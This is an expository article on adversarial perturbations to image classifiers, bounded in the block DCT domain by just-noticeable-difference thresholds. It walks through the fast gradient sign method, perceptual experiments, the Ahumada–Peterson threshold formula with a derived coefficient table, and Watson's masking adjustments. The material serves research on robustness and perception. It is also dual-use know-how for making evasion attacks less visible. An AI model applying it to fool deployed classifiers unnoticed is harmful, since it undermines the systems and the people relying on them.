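# Frequency-domain just-noticeable-difference thresholds as bounds on adversarial perturbations in the DCT domain

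## Adversarial perturbations, the block DCT and just-noticeable differences

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. For a photograph, the change is an array of numbers, one added to each colour value of each pixel. For example, a person may still recognise a panda in the altered picture when the classifier outputs "gibbon". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the altered inputs adversarial examples and classes them as evasion attacks, meaning attacks on a model that is already trained.

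Most adversarial attacks keep the perturbation small by limiting the change at every pixel to the same amount, which is convenient but matches human vision poorly. A smaller group of methods writes the image as a sum of cosine patterns and limits the change to each pattern separately, using limits from vision scientists' models of what people can see.

### The pixel bound

Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its true label and $f$ for the classifier. The attacker looks for an image $x^*$ with

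$$f(x^*) \neq y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad \|z\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |z_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$ the norm is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows without limit it becomes the max norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry, and the constraint then means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. In an 8-bit image each value lies between 0 and 255, so $\varepsilon$ is measured in grey levels.

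The bound began with an argument about precision. An 8-bit file discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reasoned, a sensible classifier should not respond to changes below that size. Classifiers do respond, and a linear model is enough to show why. Such a model computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$. If the attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so a great many invisible nudges add up to one large push. For a deep network the same recipe uses the gradient of the loss $J$, the quantity that training drives down:

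$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, and many later attacks repeat it in small steps.

Later work uses much looser bounds than one grey level. The review by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, gives 16 levels as the customary bound for attacks that must transfer from one model to another. The precision argument cannot justify a bound that large, so the only remaining justification is the assumption that people will not notice the perturbation.

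### Kinds of attack and two ways to score them

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and tries it on a victim model whose internals the attacker does not know. A universal perturbation is one fixed array that the attacker adds to every image.

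Transfer is harder, and it makes visibility a practical problem. In the 2026 review's tests, an iterated gradient-sign attack computed on the network ResNet-50 defeated ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images, but Inception-v3 on only 17.7% and a vision transformer on 7.5%. Better transfer methods narrow the gap considerably, but an attacker who relies on transfer still needs more distortion than one with full access, who can succeed with a tiny $\varepsilon$. Universal perturbations also need more distortion. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced them with a limit of 10 grey levels, and a single array then changed the predicted labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 validation images, depending on the network.

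Those last percentages are fooling rates, which differ from attack success rates. For $N$ images,

$$\text{fooling rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^*) \neq f(x_i)\big], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^*) \neq y_i\big],$$

where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The second sum runs over images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The first usually runs over everything, including images that the classifier already had wrong. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 pictures right, and a perturbation changes the label of 72 of those 80 and of 12 of the other 20. The attack success rate is 72/80, or 90%; the fooling rate is 84%. On a test set of correctly classified images the two coincide, because there $f(x_i) = y_i$.

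### Why equal pixel limits fit human vision poorly

Noise of ten grey levels shows up as grain in a photograph's clear sky but disappears in grass, where neighbouring pixels already differ by more than that. *GreedyFool* (2020) demonstrates the effect with patches of 3×3 pixels, each changed by 100 levels. People spot the patches easily in a smooth region but have trouble finding them in a textured one, even though the max norm of the change is the same in both.

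A change that nobody will notice can also have a large norm. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel, for example, makes the pixel values jump at every sharp edge. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses this example to argue that a pixel-norm ball excludes some invisible changes and includes some obvious ones.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked participants to strengthen a perturbation to a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat step by step until it looked just noticeably different from the original. Of 68 online workers, 42 passed the attention checks. For the cat, the median threshold was 35 grey levels when the changed region was a rectangle of 8×12 pixels, and 12 when it was a square of 101×101 pixels. A bound of $\varepsilon = 14$ would therefore allow both regions to change by 14 grey levels, although the typical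 participant would notice the change only in the larger one.

That result rules out the max norm, and another test in the study rules out every other $p$. If a perturbation moves $s$ colour values by $a$ levels each, its norm is $a s^{1/p}$. If a norm determined noticeability, two perturbations with the same $s$ would become noticeable at the same $a$, whatever $p$ is. The experimenters changed 288 red values in the cat picture, once at scattered random positions and once around the eyes. The median threshold was 62 levels for the scattered changes and 37 for those around the eyes. A norm can't account for this difference, because it ignores where in the picture a change falls.

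The experiment was small, with only three photographs, which workers viewed on whatever screens they had at home. Participants could also go back to the original for comparison, which people who come across an altered image usually can't do. The results are evidence against pixel norms, but they don't support replacing them with frequency thresholds, because the experiment did not test any model based on those thresholds.

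In *Perception Improvement for Free*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) compared transfer attacks at $\varepsilon = 14$ and found texture-like distortions that were easy to spot, especially in smooth regions. They attributed these distortions to the uniform bound. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that pixel norms are still widely used but calls their relation to human perception "not straightforward".

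### The block DCT

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a block of numbers as a weighted sum of cosine patterns. JPEG compression applies it to blocks of 8×8 pixels, and the attacks adopt the same block size. Let $x(n_1, n_2)$ be the pixel value in row $n_1$ and column $n_2$ of a block, both counted from 0 to 7. The block has 64 coefficients, one for each pair $(k_1, k_2)$ with $k_1$ and $k_2$ also between 0 and 7:

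$$X(k_1,k_2)=\sum_{n_1=0}^{7}\sum_{n_2=0}^{7} x(n_1,n_2)\,c(n_1,k_1)\,c(n_2,k_2),$$

$$c(n,k)=a(k)\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{16},\qquad a(0)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8}},\qquad a(k)=\tfrac{1}{2}\ \text{ for } k\ge 1.$$

To get the pixels back, multiply each of the 64 patterns $c(n_1,k_1)\,c(n_2,k_2)$ by its coefficient and add up the results. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, use this version. (In the matrix that Wang, Feng and colleagues print, the two indices inside the cosine have changed places, which would break the orthogonality they state. It looks like a misprint.)

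The index $k$ counts half-cycles of the cosine across the block. The pattern $(0,0)$ is flat, and its coefficient is 8 times the block's average brightness. A uniform block of value 128, for example, has $X(0,0) = 1024$ and zeros everywhere else. The pattern $(0,1)$ fades once from light at the left to dark at the right, while $(7,7)$ alternates almost from pixel to pixel in both directions, like a fine checkerboard. A block of clear sky consists mostly of the flat pattern and a few slow gradients, whereas a block of grass has sizeable coefficients throughout the table.

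Deng and Karam sort the 64 patterns by the sum $k_1 + k_2$. Sums from 0 to 3 count as low frequency (10 patterns), 4 to 10 as middle (44 patterns) and 11 to 14 as high (10 patterns). Perturbations confined to the low band appeared mostly as false colour, for example on the ground in an outdoor scene. Those in the middle and high bands appeared as fine texture, with spiral shapes in the middle band and sparser but locally stronger marks in the high band.

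A 224×224 image divides into 28×28 = 784 blocks per colour channel. Each block has 64 coefficients, so each channel has 50,176, the same as its number of pixels. Images whose sides are not multiples of 8 need adjusting. Deng and Karam, for example, resized images to 296×296 for a network that takes 299×299 inputs. An attacker can also apply the formula to a whole image at once, with the image's side length in place of 8, as in *RobPI* (2026). Each coefficient then describes a pattern that spans the whole image. With blocks, each coefficient describes only one part of the image, so the limits can differ between sky and grass.

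The factors $a(k)$ make the transform orthonormal. Stack the 64 pixels of a block into a vector $x$ and the coefficients into a vector $X$; then $X = C^\top x$ for a matrix with $CC^\top = I$, and so $X^\top X = x^\top C C^\top x = x^\top x$. The transform is linear, so the same holds for a perturbation:

$$\sum_k (X^*_k - X_k)^2 = \sum_i (x^*_i - x_i)^2 .$$

The orthonormal block DCT preserves the sum of squares of a perturbation but not the size of its largest entry. Raising all 64 pixels of a block by one grey level changes only one coefficient, by 8. Raising a single pixel by 8 levels changes all 64 coefficients a little. Both perturbations have a sum of squares of 64.

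This identity lets researchers divide a perturbation's energy, its sum of squares, among frequencies without losing or double-counting any. *SRAP* (2026) perturbs face photographs to obstruct face-swapping software. The paper starts from the observation that a perturbation with a small max norm can still be visible, and uses 8×8 DCT blocks to examine where the energy lies. A compact approximation of the perturbation retained 83% of the energy, and 93% of the remaining energy was high-frequency.

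### Just-noticeable differences

A just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that an observer detects at a stated rate under stated viewing conditions. The rate is usually 50%, and *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2025) describes the JND as the distortion that a random observer detects with that probability.

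The probability that people notice a change rises gradually with its size, and a just-noticeable difference (JND) is the size they notice half the time. In some experiments, the observer must pick the distorted image out of two. One JND then corresponds to 75% correct answers, because the observer sees the difference in half the trials and guesses right in half of the rest.

The JND threshold depends on display size, viewing distance, room lighting and the method of comparison. For instance, subtle changes are much easier to notice when experimenters alternate the original and altered images several times a second, making any difference flicker, than when viewers take a single unhurried look. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore hold that the threshold has no universal definition and that anyone who reports a JND should report the conditions with it.

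Viewing distance matters especially for cosine patterns because it changes their frequency in cycles per degree. Deng and Karam assume a viewer 60 cm from a screen with 31.5 pixels per centimetre, so one pixel spans about 0.03 degrees of the visual field. The finest horizontal pattern in an 8×8 block then has a frequency of about 14 cycles per degree. If the viewer moves to 30 cm, or the picture is doubled in width and height, the frequency drops to about 7 cycles per degree, where human eyes are considerably more sensitive to contrast. The same image file therefore has different thresholds at different viewing distances and display sizes.

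### One limit for each coefficient

Vision scientists estimate thresholds for individual DCT patterns from experiments with human observers. Call the estimate for coefficient $k$ its frequency JND, written $\mathrm{JND}_k$ and expressed in coefficient units; here $k$ runs over all 64 patterns in every block and colour channel. The attacks then replace the pixel bound with

$$|X^*_k - X_k| \le s \cdot \mathrm{JND}_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

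The attacker chooses a single scale factor $s$. At $s = 1$, each coefficient may change by up to its estimated threshold. A larger $s$ makes the attack stronger and the distortion more visible. Wang, Feng and colleagues leave the factor out of their constraint and introduce it as $\beta$ when they compute the perturbation. Deng and Karam call it $\lambda$ and use $\lambda = 2$.

The max-norm bound confines the perturbation to a cube with edges of length $2\varepsilon$. The new bound confines it to a box with unequal edges, whose axes point along cosine patterns instead of single pixels. In Deng and Karam's table, the coefficient of the finest pattern, $(7,7)$, may change about eleven times as much as that of $(1,3)$, one of the coarse patterns to which the eye is most sensitive. Their table is the same for every block of every image, while Wang, Feng and colleagues compute theirs separately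 for each image. In both cases the inequality limits each coefficient individually, so it does not guarantee that thousands of permitted changes will stay invisible together.

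## Measuring and predicting the visibility threshold of one DCT coefficient

Frequency thresholds come from research on image compression. JPEG divides each DCT coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, which can change the coefficient by up to half a step. Larger steps make smaller files, so engineers in the early 1990s needed to know how much each coefficient could change before viewers noticed. Researchers at NASA and IBM measured these thresholds under a few viewing conditions and fitted a formula that predicts them for others. Deng and Karam's table comes from that formula.

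### Experiments with DCT patterns on a grey screen

In *The Visibility of DCT Quantization Noise* (1993), Peterson, Ahumada and Watson reported thresholds for DCT patterns on a plain grey background. The background had a luminance of 33.2 candelas per square metre (cd/m²); luminance measures how much light a surface sends towards the eye. Observers sat in a dark room, 104 cm from the monitor. Because the monitor blurred single-pixel detail, the researchers magnified each pattern to 16×16 screen pixels, which covered 0.22 degrees of the visual field. To save time, they tested only 30 of the 64 patterns.

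Each trial had two intervals of about half a second, and the pattern appeared in one of them, chosen at random. The observer pressed a key to say which, and a beep marked a wrong answer. An adaptive procedure set the pattern's strength for each trial. After 64 trials per pattern, the experimenters fitted a curve to the share of correct answers at each strength. The threshold was the strength at which the curve reached 82% correct. At that strength the observer saw the pattern in about 64% of trials. One JND is the strength that gives 75% correct, which would be about a tenth lower on the same curve.

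The experimenters repeated the procedure with test areas of 1×1, 3×3 and 6×6 blocks. The pattern in the single block had a fixed amplitude $q$. In the larger areas, every block showed the same pattern at its own random amplitude between $-q$ and $q$, to imitate rounding errors. The threshold $q$, averaged over the patterns on a logarithmic scale, was 16.5 for one block, 14.5 for nine and 12.2 for 36.

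Those figures understate the effect of area, because $q$ is the actual strength in the single block but the maximum strength in the larger areas, where the average is $q/2$. The average strength at threshold therefore fell from 16.5 to 7.2 and then to 6.1. Probability summation, a standard theory that treats each part of the picture as a separate chance to notice something, predicts that the threshold falls with the fourth root of the area. The threshold should then fall by a factor of 1.7 from one block to nine, and by 1.4 from nine to 36. The measured factors were 2.3 and 1.2. Peterson and colleagues suggested that the second factor was small because vision is less sensitive away from the centre of gaze. The paper doesn't report the number of observers, so the exact factors deserve little weight. But the direction of the effect matters for adversarial perturbations because they usually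 change every block of an image, and a change too weak to see in one block can be visible when many blocks carry it.

A year later, Watson, Solomon and colleagues (1994) varied the viewing distance in *DCT Basis Function Visibility*. They used the same 82% criterion and again tested 30 patterns, one block at a time, on a background of 40 cd/m². Observers sat 48.7, 97.4 or 194.8 cm from the screen and viewed magnified patterns at 16, 32 or 64 pixels per degree, respectively. A block was half a degree wide at the nearest distance and an eighth of a degree at the farthest. The data were limited to two full sets of thresholds at 16 pixels per degree, five at 32 and one at 64.

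A single curve, shifted up or down for each distance, fit the results with a typical error of 2.94 decibels, or a factor of 1.4. Sensitivity is the inverse of the lowest contrast an observer can detect, and its peak was 29.8 at 64 pixels per degree and 56.2 at 32. A block covers four times the area at 32 pixels per degree as at 64, so probability summation predicts that sensitivity rises by a factor of 1.4, but it rose by 1.9. At 16 pixels per degree, sensitivity fell slightly to 51.1, even though the block was larger still. Watson and colleagues had not expected this, and pointed to the poor fit at that distance and to aspects of vision that the model leaves out. In a side test with the flat pattern, they produced the same 16 pixels per degree by magnifying the image at the middle distance. Sensitivity was higher than at the near distance, so distance may matter even when the image on the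 retina is the same size.

### The contrast sensitivity function

Both experiments sampled the contrast sensitivity function, a curve that vision scientists have measured for decades. It relates spatial frequency to sensitivity, defined as one divided by the smallest detectable contrast. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) describes the function as a model for simple patterns, such as gratings, on a uniform background. The curve shifts with luminance, colour, pattern size, orientation and the observer's age. It also shifts at short viewing distances, because the eye focuses less accurately close up, and this may help to explain the 1994 anomaly. The paper's own model combines data from 18 studies and predicts sensitivity with an error of 3.59 decibels, a factor of about 1.5.

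Sensitivity to light–dark patterns is greatest at intermediate frequencies and falls on both sides, so the visibility threshold is lowest in the middle. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (2025) puts the peak sensitivity between 2 and 4 cycles per degree, while *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses a human reference curve that peaks around 4 to 6. The peak moves with luminance and pattern size, so no single value is correct for a threshold formula.

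The eye can resolve finer detail than Deng and Karam's screen can show. In *Resolution Limit of the Eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024) found an average limit of 94 pixels per degree for black-and-white patterns, or 47 cycles per degree. Deng and Karam assume a viewer who sees 33 pixels per degree, and their finest diagonal pattern is about 20 cycles per degree. A viewer can therefore see any of the 64 patterns if its contrast is high enough.

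### The Ahumada–Peterson formula

The formula that the attacks use is older than the two experiments above. In 1992, Ahumada and Peterson, in *Luminance-Model-Based DCT Quantization for Color Image Compression*, fitted it to an earlier experiment led by Peterson, in which 15 observers looked at purely red, green or blue DCT patterns. They took the general shape of the curves from measurements with gratings that van Nes and Bouman had published in 1967. Their central assumption is that an observer detects a pattern when its luminance amplitude exceeds a threshold $T$, whatever its colour:

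$$T=\frac{T_{\min}}{r+(1-r)\cos^2\theta}\times 10^{\,K\,[\log_{10}(f/f_{\min})]^2} .$$

On logarithmic axes this is a parabola with its lowest point at $f_{\min}$, the frequency where the threshold is smallest and sensitivity is therefore highest.

**Pixel size and frequency.** Let $w_x$ and $w_y$ be the width and height of a pixel in degrees of the visual field. A block is $8w_x$ degrees wide, and a pattern with index $k$ fits $k/2$ cycles into it. Combining the two directions gives

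$$f(k_1,k_2)=\frac{1}{16}\sqrt{\frac{k_1^2}{w_x^2}+\frac{k_2^2}{w_y^2}} .$$

Viewing distance enters the formula only here, through $w_x$ and $w_y$.

When the background luminance $L$ is above 13.45 cd/m², the formula sets the minimum threshold, which is the smallest detectable amplitude, to $T_{\min}=L/S_0$. The peak sensitivity $S_0$ is 94.7, so this threshold is about 1.1% of $L$. On darker backgrounds, the minimum threshold is proportional to $L^{0.649}$, so it falls more slowly than $L$ does. Ahumada and Peterson count stray light on the screen as part of $L$, so a lamp shining on the monitor raises the thresholds.

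**Peak frequency and steepness.** Both rise slowly with luminance up to 300 cd/m² and stay constant above it:

$$f_{\min}=6.78\left(\frac{L}{300}\right)^{0.182},\qquad K=3.125\left(\frac{L}{300}\right)^{0.0706}.$$

The constant $K$ determines how quickly the threshold rises away from the peak frequency. With $K=2.87$, the value in the example below, the threshold is 1.8 times the minimum at twice the peak frequency and 11 times the minimum at four times the peak frequency. The parabola is symmetric, so the same factors apply at a half and a quarter of the peak frequency.

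A DCT pattern with both indices above zero is the product of a vertical and a horizontal wave. Because $2\cos a\cos b=\cos(a+b)+\cos(a-b)$, it is also the sum of two slanted gratings, each with half the amplitude. When pixels are square, the angle $\theta$ between the gratings satisfies $\sin\theta=2k_1k_2/(k_1^2+k_2^2)$. This angle determines the orientation factor, which multiplies the visibility threshold. If one index is zero, the gratings coincide and the factor is 1. If the indices are equal, the gratings are perpendicular and the visual system combines them poorly, which raises the threshold. Theory predicts a factor of $2^{0.75}=1.68$ in this case, but Ahumada and Peterson's data gave $r=0.7$, which makes the factor $1/r=1.43$.

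The formula does not apply to the flat pattern $(0,0)$, for which Ahumada and Peterson recommend the smaller of $T(0,1)$ and $T(1,0)$ as a cautious estimate.

A statistical test of the formula's fit rejected the assumed luminance dependence of both $f_{\min}$ and $T_{\min}$, but did not reject that of $K$ or the use of a single value of $r$. The DCT measurements also covered only three luminances, 6.8, 17.4 and 53.9 cd/m², while Deng and Karam apply the formula at about 88 cd/m². Errors in luminance may still matter less than errors in viewing distance. *Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026), a study of video, reports that display luminance affects visible quality less than viewing distance does.

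### From luminance to coefficient units

The threshold $T$ is in cd/m², but an attack needs a limit on a DCT coefficient. Suppose that an 8-bit image uses the whole range of a display from $L_{\min}$ to $L_{\max}$. One grey level is then worth $(L_{\max}-L_{\min})/255$ cd/m². If a coefficient changes by $\delta$, the inverse DCT adds a wave to the pixels with an amplitude of $\delta\,a(k_1)\,a(k_2)$ grey levels, where $a$ is the DCT's scaling factor (0.354 for a zero index, 0.5 otherwise). Setting the luminance amplitude of this wave equal to $T$ and solving for $\delta$ gives

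$$\delta=\frac{255\,T(k_1,k_2)}{a(k_1)\,a(k_2)\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})} .$$

Deng and Karam print the same expression with an extra 2 in the denominator, so their thresholds are half as large:

$$t(k_1,k_2)=\frac{255\,T(k_1,k_2)}{2\,a(k_1)\,a(k_2)\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})} .$$

The equations in the 1992 paper define $T$ as the amplitude of the wave, which is half its swing from trough to crest. A 1993 revision of the model by Ahumada, Watson and Peterson states explicitly that the threshold applies to the luminance from zero to peak. The 2 would be correct if $T$ were the full swing, and the abstract of the 1992 paper uses the phrase "peak-to-peak luminance". If $T$ is the amplitude, the matrix that Deng and Karam print for $\lambda=2$, supposedly twice the threshold, contains the Ahumada–Peterson thresholds themselves.

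### A worked example

At Deng and Karam's viewing distance of 60 cm, a pixel is 0.0303 degrees wide. Their display ranges from 0 to 175 cd/m², and for the background they take the luminance of grey level 128:

$$L=128\times\frac{175}{255}=87.8\ \text{cd/m}^2 .$$

This gives $T_{\min}=87.8/94.7=0.928$ cd/m², $f_{\min}=5.42$ cycles per degree and $K=2.865$.

Take the coefficient $(0,1)$, the single fade from light to dark. Its frequency is $1/(16\times0.0303)=2.06$ cycles per degree, well below the peak. The squared logarithmic distance from the peak is $(0.314-0.734)^2=0.176$. Multiplying by $K$ gives 0.505, and $10^{0.505}=3.20$. Since one index is zero, the orientation factor is 1, and $T=0.928\times3.20=2.97$ cd/m². Finally,

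$$t(0,1)=\frac{255\times2.97}{2\times0.354\times0.5\times175}\approx12.2 .$$

The printed entry, for twice the threshold, is 24.48, and half of that is 12.24. The next table repeats the calculation for other patterns.

| Coefficient | Frequency (cycles per degree) | Orientation factor | $T$ (cd/m²) | Threshold $t$ | Printed entry, $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (0,1) | 2.06 | 1.00 | 2.97 | 12.2 | 24.48 |
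| (0,3) | 6.19 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 3.9 | 7.81 |
| (1,3) | 6.52 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 3.2 | 6.32 |
| (2,2) | 5.83 | 1.43 | 1.33 | 3.9 | 7.77 |
| (4,4) | 11.67 | 1.43 | 2.75 | 8.0 | 16.03 |
| (7,7) | 20.42 | 1.43 | 11.82 | 34.4 | 68.78 |

Halving all 64 printed entries gives the complete set of thresholds at $\lambda=1$:

| $k_1$ \ $k_2$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
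| **0** | 17.3 | 12.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| **1** | 12.2 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| **2** | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 10.7 |
| **3** | 3.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| **4** | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 16.6 |
| **5** | 6.4 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 16.6 | 21.2 |
| **6** | 8.9 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 10.0 | 12.9 | 16.6 | 21.3 | 27.1 |
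| **7** | 12.6 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 13.1 | 16.6 | 21.2 | 27.1 | 34.4 |

The smallest entries are at $(1,3)$ and $(3,1)$, mainly because their frequency, 6.52 cycles per degree, is close to the sensitivity peak at 5.42. Coarser patterns such as $(0,1)$ have frequencies below the peak, and the fine patterns in the lower right corner have frequencies far above it.

Based on frequency alone, $(2,2)$ would be easier to see because it is closer to the peak, but its two gratings are perpendicular, which raises its threshold by 43%. $(0,3)$ has the lowest luminance threshold of the six, at 0.95 cd/m². Its threshold is no longer the lowest after conversion to coefficient units, because $a(0)$ is smaller than $a(1)$ and a coefficient with a zero index therefore needs a change 1.41 times as large to produce a wave of the same amplitude.

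These limits allow only small changes in pixel values. Changing coefficient $(1,3)$ by 3.2 changes every pixel by less than one grey level, while changing $(7,7)$ by 34.4 changes some pixels by about eight.

### How firm the numbers are

The original papers also give alternative constants that change the table considerably. The 15 observers were less sensitive than those of van Nes and Bouman, even after an adjustment for pattern size. Ahumada and Peterson mention uncorrected eyesight and display blur as possible reasons, and they suggest that anyone who wants to be sure errors are invisible use constants fitted to the older data, $S_0=193$ and $K_0=1.67$ (the value that replaces 3.125 in the formula for $K$). These constants lower the thresholds most for fine patterns, where the published table is most permissive. With Deng and Karam's display and conversion, the threshold falls from 12.2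 to 3.5 for $(0,1)$, from 3.2 to 1.5 for $(1,3)$ and from 34.4 to 6.1 for $(7,7)$.

Moving farther away can also make a perturbation easier to see, although it makes fine patterns harder to see. Increasing the viewing distance from 60 cm to 120 cm raises the frequency of the pattern $(0,1)$ to 4.1 cycles per degree, close to the peak of sensitivity, and the formula's threshold for it drops from 12.2 to 4.2. A change that was just at the threshold at 60 cm is then almost three times the threshold.

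The 1993 revision fixes this by holding the threshold flat at its minimum for all frequencies below the peak. Ahumada and colleagues acknowledge that real sensitivity falls at those frequencies, but chose the flat curve so that no new errors would appear as viewers moved away. *A Locally Adaptive Perceptual Masking Threshold Model for Image Coding* (Tran, 1994) instead computes thresholds for a range of distances and keeps the smallest for each coefficient. Deng and Karam use the 1992 curve for one distance. With the flat curve, their threshold for $(0,1)$ would be 3.8.

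The low-frequency side of the parabola is doubtful even at a fixed viewing distance. Ahumada and Peterson fitted it only to grating data at 1 cycle per degree and above, and they warn that it is not valid at low frequencies, where sensitivity falls more slowly than a parabola implies. At 30 cm, the $(0,1)$ coefficient has a frequency of about 1 cycle per degree, and the formula gives a threshold of 118, compared with 3.8 from the flat curve.

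The thresholds also depend on how many blocks change. The 1992 constants came from test patches of about 1.5 by 1.3 degrees, large enough to hold about 32 of Deng and Karam's blocks. In the 1993 revision, $S_0$ is 40 for a single block, and a separate factor lowers the threshold when more blocks contribute. For a 16×16 array of blocks, this factor is $256^{-1/4} = 0.25$. Deng and Karam's formula has no such factor. Even with one, the formula would only describe the same DCT pattern repeated across blocks, while an adversarial perturbation mixes all 64 patterns.

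These models also have gaps in how they handle colour. Ahumada and Peterson's conversion uses the luminance range of the colour channel that changes. Deng and Karam's uses the range of the whole display, which suits a grey pattern that changes red, green and blue together. On the monitor in the 1993 paper, blue supplied only 7% of the luminance of white, so changing the blue channel alone produces much less luminance contrast than Deng and Karam's formula implies. The change may still be visible as a tint, which the 1992 model doesn't account for, so the revision adds two colour channels.

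All of these thresholds describe an average observer looking for one known kind of pattern on a plain background. In the data that Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues collected, individual sensitivities to light–dark patterns typically varied by a factor of about 1.4 around the mean in the larger groups, so a perturbation at the average threshold is above threshold for many people. However, texture in a photograph can raise the threshold by hiding changes that would be visible on plain grey.

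## Adjusting the thresholds to the brightness and texture of an image

A table of 64 thresholds for plain grey sets the same limits on a perturbation in clear sky as in grass. In *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images* (1993), Watson turned such a table into a separate set of thresholds for every 8×8 block, in order to fit JPEG's rounding steps to each picture. Later researchers changed his formulas but still started from the base threshold of each pattern and adjusted it for the brightness and content of the block.

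### Watson's two steps

The first adjustment is for luminance masking, the change in a threshold caused by local brightness. Engineers call the coefficient of the flat pattern the DC coefficient. If $t_k$ is the base threshold of pattern $k$ and $X_{0,b}$ is the DC coefficient of block $b$, then

$$t_{k,b}=t_k\left(\frac{X_{0,b}}{\bar X_0}\right)^{0.649},$$

where $\bar X_0$ is the average DC coefficient of the image, or simply 1024, the value for mid-grey. Watson borrowed the exponent from Ahumada and Peterson. He could have recalculated their whole formula for the luminance of each block, but that took his workstation about a second per block, or 13 minutes for the 784 blocks of a 224×224 image. He considered the shortcut accurate above about 10 cd/m² and least accurate for the coarsest patterns.

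The other adjustment is for contrast masking, the rise in a threshold caused by similar patterns already in the image. Watson considers only the strongest case, in which a coefficient $X_{k,b}$ masks changes to itself:

$$m_{k,b}=\max\left(t_{k,b},\;|X_{k,b}|^{w}\,t_{k,b}^{\,1-w}\right).$$

A coefficient smaller than its own threshold has no effect. Above that point the threshold grows with the coefficient, at a rate that depends on $w$. There is no masking at $w=0$, and at $w=1$ the threshold equals the size of the coefficient. Watson gives 0.7 as a typical value, so a coefficient twice as large has a threshold 62% higher. He sets $w=0$ for the flat pattern, because the brightness adjustment already covers it. (His introduction describes masking as reducing the threshold, but the formula can only raise it.)

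Suppose a pattern has a base threshold of 8, in a fairly bright block with a DC coefficient of 1600, and the pattern's own coefficient is 100. Then

$$t=8\times\left(\frac{1600}{1024}\right)^{0.649}\approx10.7,\qquad m=100^{0.7}\times10.7^{0.3}\approx51 .$$

By this estimate the coefficient could fall to 49 or rise to 151 before anyone noticed. Contrast multiplies the threshold by 4.8, and brightness multiplies it by 1.3. In an equally bright patch of sky, where the same coefficient is close to zero, the threshold would stay at 10.7.

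### Measurements of masking between DCT patterns

Watson adapted his masking rule from Legge and Foley's 1980 model. A year after he proposed it, he and his colleagues tested it on DCT patterns, in the second half of the paper that varied the viewing distance. Each stimulus was a single block, a quarter of a degree wide, that combined a mask of fixed strength with a test pattern whose strength the experimenters varied to find its threshold. The test patterns were (0,0), (0,1), (0,3) and (0,7). The last three also served as masks, as did (1,0), (1,1) and (2,2) in some tests. Most masks came in six strengths, from 1.6% to 50% of the display's range. The only observer was a co-author.

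Masks raised the thresholds of neighbouring patterns as well as their own, which the 1993 formula does not allow for. Watson and colleagues therefore added a factor $f$ that weakens a mask $M$ according to its distance from the test pattern $T$ in the 8×8 table of coefficients:

$$m_T=t_T\max\left[1,\left(\frac{f(T,M)\,|X_M|}{t_T}\right)^{w}\right],\qquad f(T,M)=\exp\left(-\frac{\pi\,\|T-M\|^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right),$$

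with $\sigma_T=5.5\max(1,\|T\|)$. When $T$ and $M$ are the same pattern, $f=1$ and the old rule returns. The range of masking widens in proportion to the frequency of the test pattern, so the effect is lopsided. By the fitted formula, the coarse pattern (0,1) masks the fine pattern (0,7) at 93% of its strength, but (0,7) masks (0,1) at only 2%.

A model without masking had a typical error of 4.3 decibels, a factor of 1.64. Watson's original rule reduced the error to 4.1 decibels, and the version with neighbours reduced it to 3.0, a factor of 1.41. The comparison put the original rule at a disadvantage, because only three of the 15 combinations paired a pattern with itself. It still suggests that the rule leaves out much of the masking in a textured block, where many coefficients are large at once.

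The best-fitting exponents were also lower than 0.7, at $w=0.32$ for the original rule and $w=0.40$ for the extended one. With $w=0.32$, the threshold in the worked example would be about 22 instead of 51. One person's results aren't enough to determine the exponent, but in this example, using 0.7 instead of 0.32 more than doubles the permitted change.

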